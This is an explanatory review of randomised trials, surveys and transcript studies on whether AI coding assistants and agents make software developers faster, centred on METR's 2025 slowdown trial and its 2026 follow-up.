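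The tasks differ too. A simple web server is a common programming exercise, and Copilot was trained on a huge amount of public code from GitHub, so the model had probably learned from many similar programs. The instructions also told the freelancers everything they needed to know. A developer who fixes a fault in a large project may first have to find out why the code looks the way it does, and only a colleague might remember. Google's task required more searching through unfamiliar private code, and the saving there was smaller. But the tools and the people also differed, so the need for more context may not explain the smaller saving.

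A big advantage of set tasks is that everyone produces the same thing. If two people's programs pass the same 12 tests, the faster person has saved time on that task. A higher count of pull requests may not mean more work was done, since developers can split the same work into more of them. Cui and colleagues reply that each company's habits keep the size of a typical pull request fairly stable. This is a reasonable assumption for a trial of autocomplete lasting a few months, but it is less safe when a tool can write a whole pull request.

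The evidence on quality was mixed. Developers with Copilot ran 38% more builds, meaning they tried more often to assemble their code into a working program. That could reflect more work, or more trial and error with suggestions they did not fully understand. At Accenture the share of builds that succeeded fell by 17%, which fits the second explanation. At Microsoft that share barely changed, and reviewers approved pull requests about 10% more often.

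Much of this evidence comes from companies with a commercial interest in the results. Three of the four researchers behind the web-server trial worked at GitHub or its owner, Microsoft, and Paradis and colleagues acknowledge that they were evaluating their own team's tools. Random assignment limits how much such interests can bias a result, but it doesn't stop them from influencing which tasks researchers choose or which results they publish.

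### Whether the time comes back later

Faster coding is worth less if the next developer needs extra time to change the code. In late 2024, Borg and colleagues tested for this problem with 151 participants, 95% of them professional developers. Some participants first added a feature to a Java web application with AI, and others did so without it. New participants then each received one of the resulting programs at random to extend without AI.

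The second group took about as long whether or not the original author had used AI. The quality of their code, which the researchers scored partly by counting known warning signs, did not differ significantly either. Any benefit or harm from the earlier use of AI was probably small, though its direction is uncertain. Random assignment gave both kinds of code to similar developers, but it could not remove differences between the original authors. The experiment also covered only one later change to each program, whereas software projects go through hundreds. Borg and colleagues warn that over that time unnecessary code could build up and developers could stop understanding their own systems.

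In the first stage, the median completion time was 30.7% lower for developers who used AI than for those who didn't. Borg and colleagues treat this as an observational result, so it is weaker evidence than the randomised comparison in the second stage. They estimate a 55.9% reduction in completion time for people who already used AI habitually, which could reflect practice with the tools or differences in the kind of developer who adopts them.

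Using AI may also harm developers' own skills. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers who had never used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once, to complete two short tasks with it. Half could consult a chat assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, which could see their code and write a complete, correct solution on request. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

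The AI group scored 4.15 points lower out of 27, which the paper reports as a 17% difference (p = 0.010). The largest gap was in questions about finding errors, a skill needed to review AI-written code. The AI group was not significantly faster (p = 0.39), but the 35-minute limit may have hidden part of an advantage, because four of the 26 people without AI ran out of time on the second task while everyone with AI finished it.

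The assistant could write the whole answer, but it saved little time. Screen recordings show that some people spent up to 11 minutes composing questions, and 9 of the 25 AI users with recordings never asked for code. The four who had the assistant do the whole task finished fastest, in 19.5 minutes on average, but scored only 39% on the quiz. Seven who asked only about concepts took 22 minutes and scored 65%. Participants chose how to use the assistant and the groups were tiny, so those who scored higher may have done so partly because they were better programmers.

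An earlier pilot with 20 people shows how sensitive such results are to the task. The AI group was clearly faster, mainly because people without AI got stuck on ordinary Python syntax unrelated to Trio. After Shen and Tamkin added syntax hints to the instructions, the AI group was no longer significantly faster, but it still learned less.

Shen and Tamkin's first two pilots failed because many people assigned to work without AI used it anyway. About 35% did so at first, and about 25% still did after explicit warnings. Shen and Tamkin then moved to another recruitment platform where they could check screen recordings. Undetected cheating will make a trial understate the effect of AI, because some of the people in the no-AI group are also using it.

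### Few trials of coding agents

The positive trials mainly tested autocomplete, chat assistants and tools for small edits. Very few randomised trials have tested agents. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) describes studies of coding agents as rare. *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026) lists only two studies of Cursor, one of the longest-established agents. One is METR's slowdown trial. The other recorded how 19 developers working on 33 issues divided the work with the agent, but did not test whether it saved them time.

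Experiments with newer models do not necessarily measure whether AI makes developers faster. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) observed ten experienced developers extending a web application in March 2026 with Copilot running Claude Sonnet 4.6, a far more capable model than those in the early trials. All ten had the assistant, so their completion times cannot show how long the work would have taken without it.

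## The 2025 trial in which experienced developers took longer with AI

METR's trial is the best-known randomised test of coding agents. Between February and June 2025, Becker and colleagues had 16 experienced developers do 246 real tasks in software projects they already worked on, and randomly chose which tasks they could use AI for. Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI. The developers had expected AI to save them time, and afterwards they still believed it had.

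### How the trial worked

From 51 open-source developers who filled in an interest form, Becker and colleagues picked about 20 with a long record on their project, and 16 of them provided the final data. These 16 averaged five years and 1,500 commits on their projects. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code and were about ten years old. Two of them, Hugging Face's Transformers and EleutherAI's GPT-NeoX, are used to train and run language models, but they supplied only 12 of the 246 tasks. The trial is therefore evidence more about expert software work in general than about AI research.

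Each developer listed issues they wanted to work on anyway, splitting large ones into pieces of two hours or less where possible. They forecast how long each issue would take with and without AI. For each issue, Becker and colleagues then used a simulated coin flip to decide whether the developer could use AI. The developers finished 136 issues with AI allowed and 110 without it, averaging two hours each.

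In METR's trial, the tasks existed before anyone knew which ones would allow AI. If developers had known in advance that they could use AI for a task, they might have made the task bigger or split one job into three. The company trials of Copilot, which counted pull requests, could not rule this out.

On tasks where AI was allowed, developers could use any AI tools they chose, or none. On the other tasks they could not use generative AI of any kind, including language-model autocomplete. METR paid them $150 an hour in both cases. Most used Cursor Pro, which METR provided along with half an hour of live training. They used its agent in 55% of the AI-allowed tasks and its chat in 48%, mainly with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best models at the time. The trial therefore covers both interactive agents, in their first months of wide use, and older ways of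 using AI.

Developers reported how long they actively worked on each issue, including any changes after review. Their code had to be acceptable to the project, with the tests, documentation and style its reviewers expected. This is a much higher standard than passing the automatic tests in the web-server trial of Copilot.

### From the raw times to 19%

Tasks in the AI group took 34% longer on average, but this comparison overstates the slowdown because the coin flips happened to put slightly harder tasks in that group. Before the flips, developers had forecast that, without AI, the tasks in the AI group would take 116 minutes and those in the other group 106 minutes. A gap of this size could easily arise by chance (p = 0.28).

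Becker and colleagues correct for this with a regression, a method that finds the formula which best fits the data. Theirs is

log T = α + β × AI + δ × log F + ε

T is the time a task took, and F is the time the developer forecast it would take without AI. "AI" equals 1 if the developer was allowed to use AI and 0 otherwise. α and δ describe how forecasts usually relate to actual times, and ε covers everything else that made a task quicker or slower than expected. β is the effect of allowing AI. Because the formula uses logarithms, the percentage change in time is e^β − 1, so an increase of 19% corresponds to a β of about 0.17.

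The formula compares tasks that developers expected to take equally long, so a task doesn't count against AI merely for being long. Developers made these forecasts before coin flips decided whether AI was allowed, so the forecasts couldn't depend on the assignment.

The difference in forecasts explains much of the gap between 34% and 19%. The AI group's tasks were forecast to take about 9% longer, and dividing 1.34 by 1.09 gives an increase of roughly 22%. The use of logarithms probably explains much of the rest, since they give less weight to the few tasks that took extremely long.

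The main estimate is that developers took 19% longer with AI, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 2% to 39% longer (p ≈ 0.03), so the exact figure deserves little weight. The trial is fairly good evidence that AI did not make these developers much faster, and weaker evidence that it made them slower.

Becker and colleagues also repeated the analysis in other ways.

| Version of the analysis | Estimated increase in time with AI |
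|---|---|
| Main estimate | 19% |
| Simple ratio of average times | 34% |
| Without 25 early tasks that used another method of random assignment | 20% |
| Only developers who finished every task they had committed to | 21% |
| Only developers who used similar code editors with and without AI | 24% |
| Length of screen recordings instead of reported times | 25% |
| Extreme assumptions about the later work on 27 unreviewed tasks | 14% or 23% |

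All of these are increases, so the slowdown doesn't depend on one choice of method. But they all come from the same 16 developers, so they can't show whether 16 others would have produced the same result.

The regression could also understate how much AI slows developers, because it assumes that AI changes how long tasks take without making those times less predictable. If AI saved a little time on most tasks but wasted many hours on a few, the average time would rise by more than the regression estimates.

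### What people expected, and what they remembered

Before the results were known, Becker and colleagues asked 34 economists and 54 machine-learning experts to predict them, and offered most of these forecasters up to $50 for accuracy. Both groups knew how the trial worked and how much experience the developers had. The table shows their average predictions and the developers' own estimates for a task that takes 100 minutes without AI.

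| Source of the estimate | Change in time | Time with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | −39% | 61 minutes |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | −38% | 62 minutes |
| Developers' forecast | −24% | 76 minutes |
| Developers' estimate after the trial | −20% | 80 minutes |
| Measured effect | +19% | 119 minutes |

The developers' main forecasting error was underestimating how long tasks would take with AI. Based on the published averages, they expected these tasks to take 87 minutes, but they took about 135. Tasks without AI took roughly 100 minutes, close to the forecast of 106. Forecasts and actual times had a correlation of about 0.6 both with and without AI.

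The developers had some idea of which tasks suited AI better than others, but they overestimated the time savings across the whole range of tasks. AI did not slow them down on tasks where they expected to save at least a third of the time, and the less they expected to save, the larger the slowdown was.

METR (2025) considers this gap between belief and measurement stronger evidence than the slowdown itself, and more likely to hold in other settings. The arithmetic supports the first claim. Even if AI increased the time taken by only 2%, the favourable end of the interval, the developers were still far off in believing that it had saved them 20%.

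It is less certain how far the gap extends to other settings. Each developer gave one overall estimate in an exit survey, and the exit interviews took place up to six weeks after their last task. (Second Thoughts' *Not So Fast*, an otherwise careful account of the trial, describes these as separate estimates for each task.) People may remember a few impressive successes better than a series of small delays. METR had also welcomed the developers to its "Human Uplift Pilot", a name that might have encouraged them to report a gain.

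Nate Rush, who led the trial with Joel Becker, told Davison in *Does AI really make coding faster?* that their work does not fully explain the gap. People may confuse less effort with less time. Some developers found work with AI less tiring, though others noticed no difference, and 69% went on using Cursor after the trial, perhaps because it gave them some benefit other than speed. Even so, the result is a good reason to distrust people's own estimates of how much time AI saves them, even when they are skilled and have just spent weeks using it.

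### Where the time went

The developers recorded their screens as they worked. METR had people label what the developer was doing at each moment in 128 of these recordings, which totaled 143 hours. Becker and colleagues then dropped recordings with cheating, broken video or a length that differed from the reported time by more than 20%, which left 74 recordings totaling 84 hours.

When AI was allowed, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking for information, and instead spent time writing prompts, waiting for answers and checking the AI's output. Reviewing and cleaning up that output took about 9% of their time, or about 11 minutes of a 119-minute task, and waiting took about 4%, or about 5 minutes.

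Developers were also idle for a somewhat larger share of the time. One said he spent the wait on Twitter, though another never waited more than about 20 seconds. In an account that Davison quotes, Quentin Anthony, one of the 16 participants, also mentions social media as a cause of delay. His main explanation is that developers treat a language model as a "magic bullet". They keep trying to get it to solve a difficult problem in one attempt, even when the chance is tiny, because that's more enjoyable than working through the problem themselves.

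These shares are rough because the labellers started with shorter recordings and many developers didn't record small changes after a review. The recordings show how developers divided their time, but they can't prove which activity caused the slowdown.

### Five likely causes

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown. They found evidence for five, unclear evidence on ten and evidence against six. They warn against relying on any single comparison, since the trial was too small to divide into reliable subgroups.

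**Over-optimism.** Developers were allowed but not required to use AI, so any who noticed that it was wasting their time could have stopped. The slowdown is therefore hard to explain unless developers mistakenly believed that AI was saving them time, or kept using it for some other benefit.

AI has less to offer developers who know a project well enough to see what to change and where. In the second half of the trial, developers rated their experience with each type of task beforehand, and AI slowed them down more on the types they knew best. Their notes fit this pattern. One developer who had never used Git hooks, small programs that run automatically when someone saves a commit, thought the task would have taken three hours longer without AI. Another doubted that an AI agent could ever beat the dedicated maintainer of a very specialised part of the code.

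**Large and complex projects.** Developers reported that AI did worse in big files and on changes that affected many parts of a project. In one case, it made odd changes elsewhere in the code, which the developer had to find and remove. The idea that project size and complexity slowed developers down rests mainly on their comments, because the trial included no small, new projects for comparison.

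Cursor's output was unreliable, and developers accepted fewer than 44% of the code changes it generated. They often read, tested or edited a suggestion before rejecting it, so a failed attempt could take a lot of time. One developer spent at least an hour trying to use AI to solve an issue, then undid everything and wrote the code himself. Accepted code also took work. Three-quarters of the developers said they read every line of it, and 56% often had to make major changes.

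A developer may have unwritten knowledge about the code, such as that one strange line has to stay because an old version of the software depends on it. The AI can't take this into account unless the developer explains it, and explaining every such detail in a prompt takes time. One developer compared AI to a new contributor who doesn't know the right place to make a change.

The last four causes all raise the human expert's performance relative to the AI's, and they apply less to someone starting a small program or working in unfamiliar code. This may help explain why the freelancers in the web-server trial gained so much from a much weaker tool.

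### Did developers do more work with AI?

AI tasks may have taken longer because developers did more work on them, and this is the most serious challenge to the interpretation of the result. Although the tasks were defined in advance, developers could still add features, handle more unusual cases or write more tests. Per hour of forecast time, they wrote 47% more lines of code when they could use AI. If all those lines were useful, developers would have produced about 24% more code per hour worked (1.47 ÷ 1.19), making them more productive with AI even though the tasks took longer.

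There are good reasons to doubt that extra work caused the slowdown. The difference in lines of code is not statistically significant (p = 0.16), and AI often writes longer code that does the same thing. Becker and colleagues also told Second Thoughts that line counts vary wildly between tasks, partly because of large automatically generated files. And the developers who said that AI had led them to do more slowed down less than the others, when they should have slowed down most if extra work were the cause.

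That last comparison relies on developers' own judgment of how much they had added, and they judged time poorly. Some gave clear examples of extra work, such as tedious improvements they made only because AI was available. So extra work may explain part of the 19% slowdown, but nobody has shown that it explains most of it.

A related possibility is that AI led to worse code, which then needed more repair after review. Developers spent 15 minutes on changes after review when AI was allowed and 9 minutes when it was not, but this difference could also be due to chance. Becker and colleagues saw no obvious difference in the quality of the pull requests.

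### Objections to the measurement

**The sample is small.** Only 16 developers took part, and they contributed between 2 and 28 tasks each. But the number of tasks, 246, matters more for estimating how AI affected these particular developers, because each task was randomly assigned separately. Every developer worked both with and without AI, so differences in skill between people can't explain the result. About three-quarters of the developers were slower with AI, but the individual estimates are too noisy to support strong conclusions about any one of them.

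The small number of people matters more for conclusions about developers in general. Becker and colleagues accounted for the possibility of recruiting a different 16 by repeatedly drawing developers, and then tasks, at random from their data. This made the interval somewhat wider. The original interval starts at just 2%, so a slightly wider one could include zero.

**Tasks may have affected each other.** Recht (2025) argues in *Are developers finally out of a job* that the margin of error is largely meaningless. The usual calculation assumes that the time a task takes depends only on whether AI was allowed for that task. But developers chose the order of their tasks after they knew which ones allowed AI, and sometimes worked on several at once. Someone might do the no-AI tasks in the morning, when fresh, and leave the AI tasks for the evening, which would make AI look slower than it was.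 A developer might also learn something during one task that speeds up the next.

This is a real weakness. No developer reported choosing the order in this way, but Becker and colleagues didn't observe the developers' whole working day and can't rule it out. A random order would have removed the problem but made the work less natural.

Recht also objects that the formula assumes the same percentage effect for everybody. This matters less, because with random assignment a single β still gives a sensible average when AI helps some people and hurts others. He accepts the broader lesson that people are far too optimistic about what AI does for their productivity.

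**Developers reported their own times.** The developers who misjudged AI's effect also supplied the data that showed they were wrong, but they tracked their time task by task, which is much easier than estimating an overall effect weeks later. Screen recordings provide a check on their reports. On the tasks with usable recordings, the slowdown was 25% by video length and 24% by the developers' reports.

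**Everyone knew which tasks allowed AI**, because a coding agent has no equivalent of a placebo. Developers might have worked especially hard on the no-AI tasks to prove that they could outperform the AI. Second Thoughts argues that this effect should have faded as the novelty wore off, and the slowdown showed no sign of fading. This is only weak evidence against the effect, because there were so few tasks at each stage of the trial.

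The hourly pay raises a similar concern, because it gave developers no financial reason to hurry and AI tasks offered more natural pauses when they could get distracted. Becker and colleagues considered paying a bonus for each finished issue, but feared that developers would split up their work or lower their standards. They expect the hourly rate made little difference. It applied to both kinds of task, so it could distort the comparison only if developers wasted paid time more readily when using AI.

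**Some developers broke the rules or didn't use the tool.** The recordings show three cases of AI use in 54 no-AI tasks, and no prompts to a model in 16% of the AI-allowed tasks. Both would shrink any measured effect, so they can't explain why tasks took longer with AI.

**Abandoned tasks do not appear to explain the slowdown.** If developers had given up on hard issues mainly when AI was not allowed, the remaining no-AI tasks would have been easier, making AI look slower by comparison. But the unfinished tasks were split almost evenly, with seven in the no-AI group and six in the AI group. Developers deliberately dropped another 24, most often because the issue proved too hard. They said these decisions had nothing to do with whether they could use AI, and Becker and colleagues agreed after reading the dropped issues.

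### Were these the right developers, using AI in the right way?

A common reaction was that the developers had too little practice with Cursor. Most had used chatbots for tens or hundreds of hours, but only 44% had used Cursor before the trial. The programmer Simon Willison suggested that AI coding has a steep learning curve and that the participants were still at the start of it.

There is limited evidence that experience with Cursor reduced the slowdown. Developers who had used Cursor before slowed down about as much as those who hadn't. Excluding each person's first eight AI-allowed tasks made no clear difference, and neither did having up to about 50 hours of experience. Only one developer was recorded as having more than 50 hours, and that developer was about 25% faster with AI. Many readers took this as a sign that expert Cursor users benefit. After publication, a second participant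 told METR that he had misreported his experience and had used Cursor for over 100 hours before the trial. He was slower with AI, and including him brings the average effect for the experienced group to roughly zero.

Replying to Willison on behalf of Becker and colleagues, Rush points out that some earlier trials found speed-ups among people with no more practice than these developers. He adds that someone who has used AI for a thousand hours may have become worse at working without it, in which case a trial would find a large speed-up even if that person was no faster with AI than they used to be alone. Rush accepts that some skills may take hundreds of hours to learn, and that the trial provides little evidence about them. The evidence therefore counts against a short learning curve but not a long one.

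The experiment may also have encouraged people to use AI too much. Second Thoughts counts 70 tasks by developers who said they used AI as normal, 119 by developers who were experimenting with it and 57 by developers who used it as much as possible. Those who used it as normal slowed down less, but they still didn't speed up. Becker and colleagues describe the differences between these groups as unclear, but several developers said that the trial led them to use AI in unproductive ways. Part of the 19% slowdown could therefore come from trying out a new tool, which will also slow down any company that adopts one for a while.

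Recruitment is harder to check. A developer who depends on AI might refuse to join a trial that forbids it for half of their tasks. No developer gave this as a reason beforehand, but one participant said afterwards that he would probably not take part again because of it. The trial may therefore have missed the heaviest users, who may also gain the most from AI. Becker and colleagues could not test this because they had no data on people who never signed up. The problem became much more serious in METR's next trial. METR (2026) reports that so many developers refused to work without AI that it no longer trusts the estimate.

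The choice of tasks could have a similar effect. Developers described the issues as normal work but on the small side, and the trial left out design discussions and reviews of other people's code. They also chose which issues to submit, so they could have held back any they didn't want to do without AI. Small, well-defined issues are usually easier for AI, but experts also finish them quickly, so it isn't clear which way this would bias the result.

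### What the authors do not claim

Becker and colleagues caution that their trial doesn't show that AI fails to speed up most software developers, since these 16 don't represent the profession, and that it doesn't cover other kinds of work. They think better prompts, much more practice or tools tailored to a project might speed up even the same people on the same projects, and that future models might too. They estimate that some of the 16 were already faster with AI.

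METR considered emphasizing the developers' overestimates and playing down the slowdown, which it thought people would misread as a claim about AI tools in general. It decided against this because it was confident in the measurement and thought that a finding that surprised its own researchers might be one they especially should not soften. The result was in some tension with evidence METR had recently published that AI systems could complete software tasks that take people one to two hours.

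The two findings can both be right, because they use different standards of success. The earlier research used answers that a program could score automatically, while the code in the trial had to satisfy the project's maintainers. Becker and colleagues mention early evidence that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, working alone as an agent, could often write the core of a solution to issues from some of the same projects, but typically left out important tests and documentation or broke the project's style rules. A developer would still have had to fix these problems before anyone could merge the code.

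## Why the follow-up trial broke down, and what surveys and transcripts add

METR began a second trial in August 2025 to see how AI's effect was changing as the tools improved. The design was nearly the same, but many developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI. Becker, Rush and colleagues published the results in February 2026 in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* and called them unreliable. METR has since tried other methods, including a study of coding transcripts, a large survey and a trial in which everybody uses AI.

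### What the second trial found

Ten of the original 16 developers returned, and METR recruited 47 more. The 57 developers submitted over 800 tasks from 143 code repositories. The new recruits' projects were more varied than those in the first trial, and some were smaller, newer and less mature. METR paid the developers $50 an hour, down from $150.

| Group | Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval | Equivalent speed |
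|---|---|---|---|---|
| First trial, early 2025 | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% | 0.84 times |
| Second trial, returning developers | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% | 1.22 times |
| Second trial, new recruits | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% | 1.04 times |

Both intervals from the second trial include zero, so neither result rules out that AI made no difference. Bowley (2026) noticed in *METR's developer productivity research* that people were nonetheless sharing the 18% figure as proof of a productivity boost, which METR had not claimed.

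The change from 19% more time to 18% less is still striking. A rough calculation from the two intervals suggests that chance alone would produce a gap this wide only about 2% of the time. But the pay, the tasks and the group of developers had changed along with the tools. The 19% covers all 16 original developers and the 18% only the ten who came back, who may have been the ones AI suited better.

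Trials of the same thing also tend to disagree by more than their margins of error suggest. One outside analysis, *modelling variation in the metr uplift study*, estimated that if repeats of METR's slowdown trial varied as much as medical and economic trials do, they might find anything from 55% less time to 193% more, even if AI had not improved. The range is so wide because its assumptions come from other fields, but it is a good reason not to treat the two trials as points on a trend.

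The first trial suggested that AI helps least in large, old projects that the developer knows very well. Some of the new recruits worked on smaller and younger projects, so the new recruits as a group might have been expected to gain more than the returning developers. Their estimated gain was smaller, but the difference could easily be chance.

### Why METR does not trust the data

The main problem was that the trial left out some developers and tasks, probably the ones AI helped most. More developers than before declined to take part because they did not want to do half of their work without AI. One original participant told METR he was torn because he wanted to help update the result but really liked using AI.

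Of the developers who did take part, 30% to 50% told METR they had not submitted some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One developer avoided issues that would take two hours with AI but 20 hours by hand. Another compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber.

This had already begun on a smaller scale in the first trial. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, a participant says that he did not submit tasks that seemed too important or daunting to risk having to do without AI. He also left out large, open-ended new projects because they were harder to package as study tasks, though he thought AI might have saved more time on them.

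Cutting pay from $150 to $50 an hour made the problem worse by giving developers less reason to put up with tedious work. METR thinks developers' higher expectations of AI were the main cause and the pay cut contributed, but it can't separate the two effects because pay and tools changed at the same time.

Some developers were also less likely to finish a task if it was randomly assigned to be done without AI, and one finished none of his no-AI tasks. If the abandoned tasks were mostly hard ones, AI would look less useful than it was. The first trial seems to have avoided this bias.

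Agents also made working time harder to record. In the first trial, a developer usually worked on one issue and waited briefly for the AI. By late 2025, developers often gave an agent a task and worked on something unrelated until it finished. Suppose the agent runs for 40 minutes and the developer spends ten minutes instructing it and checking the result. Recording 50 minutes would include time she spent on other work, while recording ten would leave out any slowdown from switching between the two jobs. Developers may have differed in which they recorded.

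Finally, developers may not have produced the same work in the two groups of tasks. Some said that the quality of their code, or the amount of tests and documentation they wrote, differed depending on whether they had AI. Others had begun to choose work that suits agents, so the time saved on those tasks may be a poor measure of the value gained.

METR thinks the missing developers and tasks probably make its estimates a lower bound on the true gain. It adds that they seem to be a minority, which limits the bias. METR also thinks, based on conversations with participants, that AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than in early 2025, but it considers the trial very weak evidence of how much more.

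### How withheld tasks bias a trial

Random assignment cannot fix this problem, because it only applies to tasks that developers submit. To see how large the error can be, suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take an hour without AI.

| | Share of tasks | Time saved by AI | Hours without AI | Hours with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Submitted to the trial | 60% | 10% | 6 | 5.4 |
| Withheld | 40% | 60% | 4 | 1.6 |
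| All tasks | 100% | 30% | 10 | 7 |

The trial measures a saving of 10%, which is correct for the submitted tasks, but AI saves 30% across all her work. The trial would therefore show her working 1.11 times as fast with AI, when she really works 1.43 times as fast. A larger trial would not correct this, because more tasks of the same kind would only make the 10% more precise. If the developers with the most to gain also stayed out of the trial, the error would be larger still.

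The example assumes that she knows which tasks AI would speed up. If she were wrong, and AI would also have saved only 10% on the tasks she withheld, the trial's estimate would be right. Developers' beliefs about AI were badly wrong on average in the first trial, so METR's lower bound depends on whether developers can at least tell which tasks AI helps with more.

METR published the data, which allowed outside analysis. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) uses the forecasts that developers made before each coin flip. Tasks took about 6% less time with AI overall, about 12% less where developers had expected AI to save at least an hour, and about 5% less on the rest. Developers therefore seem to have had some sense of where AI helps, as they did in the first trial.

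This analysis is suggestive at best. TFD, a pseudonymous blogger, tried several ways of dividing the tasks and chose the one-hour cut-off partly because it gave a larger difference. Choosing a cut-off this way tends to exaggerate the true difference. The cut-off also favours long tasks, because saving an hour on a ten-hour task means cutting the time by only 10%. The analysis gives no margins of error.

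TFD also estimated a separate effect for each developer, using a model that pulls extreme results towards the average, because a developer with few tasks can look very fast or very slow by luck. The largest individual time saving was about 25%. TFD then estimated the overall saving under deliberately generous assumptions. If the trial had missed half of all tasks and developers, and these resembled the tasks and the developer with the largest gains in the data, the overall saving would be about 20%.

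The 20% figure assumes that the missing tasks resemble the best of those developers submitted, but developers withheld tasks because they expected them to be exceptional. The figure is therefore neither a corrected estimate nor an upper limit. On the issue that takes two hours with AI and 20 without it, AI would save 90% of the time if the developer's estimates were right, but we can't check them by analysing the submitted tasks.

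### Trials that might still work

METR proposed several ways to fix the experiment. One is to run a shorter, more intense trial, perhaps with higher pay, because developers who won't give up AI for months might do so for a few days. Another is to assign each developer, instead of each task, to work with or without AI, which would give developers less reason to hold back particular tasks. But even more people might refuse if they had to give up AI completely instead of half the time. Assigning by developer is also less precise, because differences in skill between 57 people are much harder to average out than differences between 800 tasks done by the same people.

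METR could also return to fixed tasks, as in the early Copilot trials, where everyone did the same task and so nobody could withhold any. *we need to get serious about uplift studies* proposes a cheap version. Researchers would choose about 50 tasks, such as writing a basic JavaScript interpreter, and estimate once how long each takes without AI. They would then pay engineers to do the tasks with every important new model. If a task took an hour on average with AI, each round would cost roughly $10,000, or perhaps ten times that for specialists such as AI researchers. Nobody would have to work without AI, but the results would depend on the accuracy of the original estimates. If the estimate for the interpreter were 80 hours and the true figure were 40, the measured uplift would be twice what it should be.

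The pilot in METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (30 November 2026) compares two AI models instead of relying on guesses. Michal Bravansky and Khalid Mahamud randomly assigned participants either Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 or its newer Fable 5, and asked them all to speed up a script for fine-tuning, which is extra training that adapts an existing model to a particular purpose. Each participant had eight hours, counting only their own active work and not the agent's.

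People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, which METR reports as a 1.8-fold speed-up. The task is much closer to AI research than most tasks in the earlier trials. Both groups had a capable model, so no participant had a reason to refuse.

The pilot measures the gain from a better model, not the gain from AI as a whole. If Opus 4.6 doubled people's speed on this task, then Fable 5 would make them about 3.6 times as fast as they would be alone. If Opus 4.6 slowed them by a tenth, Fable 5 would make them about 1.6 times as fast. The pilot's results are consistent with either case. The task, making a script faster, also suits AI unusually well, because a timer shows at once whether a change worked. Performance on a single task of this kind is weak evidence of how much a newer model helps people decide what to research.

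### What coding transcripts show

A coding agent leaves a transcript of each session, with the developer's instructions, the agent's actions and the changes to the code. METR tested whether such records could replace a trial, using 5,305 Claude Code transcripts that seven of its technical staff produced in January 2026. For each person and day, the study calculated

time savings factor = estimated time without AI ÷ time spent with AI

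To measure the time spent, the analysis divided the day into ten-minute windows and counted those in which the person typed at least one message. A window counted once even if the person was directing several agents. The language model GPT-5 read a condensed version of each transcript and estimated how long an experienced engineer who knew the project would have needed without AI. It was told to count only successful work and to give no credit for setting up agents or for fixing trivial bugs that an agent had introduced.

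For example, someone who typed messages in 12 windows would have spent two hours with AI. If GPT-5 estimated the successful work at eight hours, the factor for that day would be 4.

The seven people's factors ranged from about 1.5 to about 13. METR calls these a "soft upper bound" on how much AI raised each person's productivity.

The estimates of time without AI are probably too long. METR compared GPT-5's estimates with 34 made by its staff. They typically differed by a factor of two or three, and GPT-5's were usually higher. GPT-5 tends to count a task as successful if the user left without complaining. It also reads each transcript separately, so it can count work that the user later undid. Its estimates are for a generic experienced engineer, while people usually do the work they specialise in and would finish sooner. When several staff estimated their own savings over a few days, all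 their figures were lower than the study's.

The measured time with AI may also be too short. If a developer reads an agent's code for 25 minutes without typing, most of that time may not be counted. Careful review is among the most time-consuming parts of using an agent, so leaving some of it out would make the tool look faster than it is.

Even a correct factor would apply only to work that people chose to give to Claude Code. Some of that was work they would not otherwise have done, which METR had earlier called "Cadillac tasks". One staff member reviewed eight of his pull requests and judged that about three and a half would not have existed without AI. Those accounted for about 47% of the time that all eight would have taken by hand.

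Most people also spend part of the day on other things. METR gives the example of a researcher who codes with Claude for four hours with a speedup factor of 4, then spends four hours in meetings. Without AI, the day's work would have taken 20 hours, so the overall factor is 2.5. Even that may be too high, because it is based on the work she does in a day with AI. If she used to split her day evenly between coding and meetings, the factor for that old day's work is only 1.6 by Amdahl's law.

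The bound is soft because somebody might gain even more from AI on work that leaves no Claude Code transcript, such as research in a chat window. METR doubts that this was true of its own staff.

The person with the highest factor averaged at least 2.3 main agents running at once on active days, while the other six averaged between 1.05 and 1.52. Both of METR's developer trials timed issues one by one, so they could miss most of the benefit of running agents side by side. But a sample of seven is too small to show that parallel agents caused the higher factor, and the extra tasks done in parallel may be less important.

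The transcripts are better evidence that some people had changed how they work by January 2026 than of how much more they achieved. If GPT-5's estimates were two or three times too high, a factor of 13 would still be well above 1, but a factor of 1.5 would fall below 1.

### What technical workers report

Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 people who do technical work. Academics and PhD students were the largest group, with 129 people, followed by software engineers (87), researchers (71) and founders or managers (48). Respondents had programmed for 12 years on average but had used coding agents for only seven months. Half of them regularly used Claude Code.

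In one question about speed, respondents estimated how much longer their tasks would have taken without AI, and the median answer was 3 times. Three more questions were about value: how many months they would have needed without AI to deliver work as valuable as last month's, how many copies of themselves without AI their team would have to hire to replace them, and what fraction of the value they would have produced without it. The medians for these ranged from 1.4 to 2 times.

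Reported gains in speed are probably higher than reported gains in value because of Cadillac tasks. Suppose an academic spends a tenth of her week using AI to build a website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand, and AI doesn't affect the rest of her work. By METR's arithmetic, the same tasks would have taken her 3.9 weeks without AI (0.9 + 0.1 × 30), so she could truthfully report working nearly four times as fast, even if the website adds almost no value. METR expected many such cases and was surprised that the gap between speed and value wasn't larger.

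Value is closer to what matters for the development route, since a researcher who does more unimportant work does not bring better AI any sooner, but value is also harder to judge. The questions about months and the fraction of value should give matching answers, because someone who would have needed two months instead of one would have produced half as much per month. The answers differed noticeably.

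There are stronger reasons to doubt the figures. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and those with unusual views about AI may have been more likely to reply. METR's own staff reported smaller gains in value than any other group. METR leans slightly towards the explanation that its staff were more accurate because they knew how far developers had overestimated AI in the 2025 trial. But that knowledge may have led them to overcorrect, or their work might offer less for AI to do.

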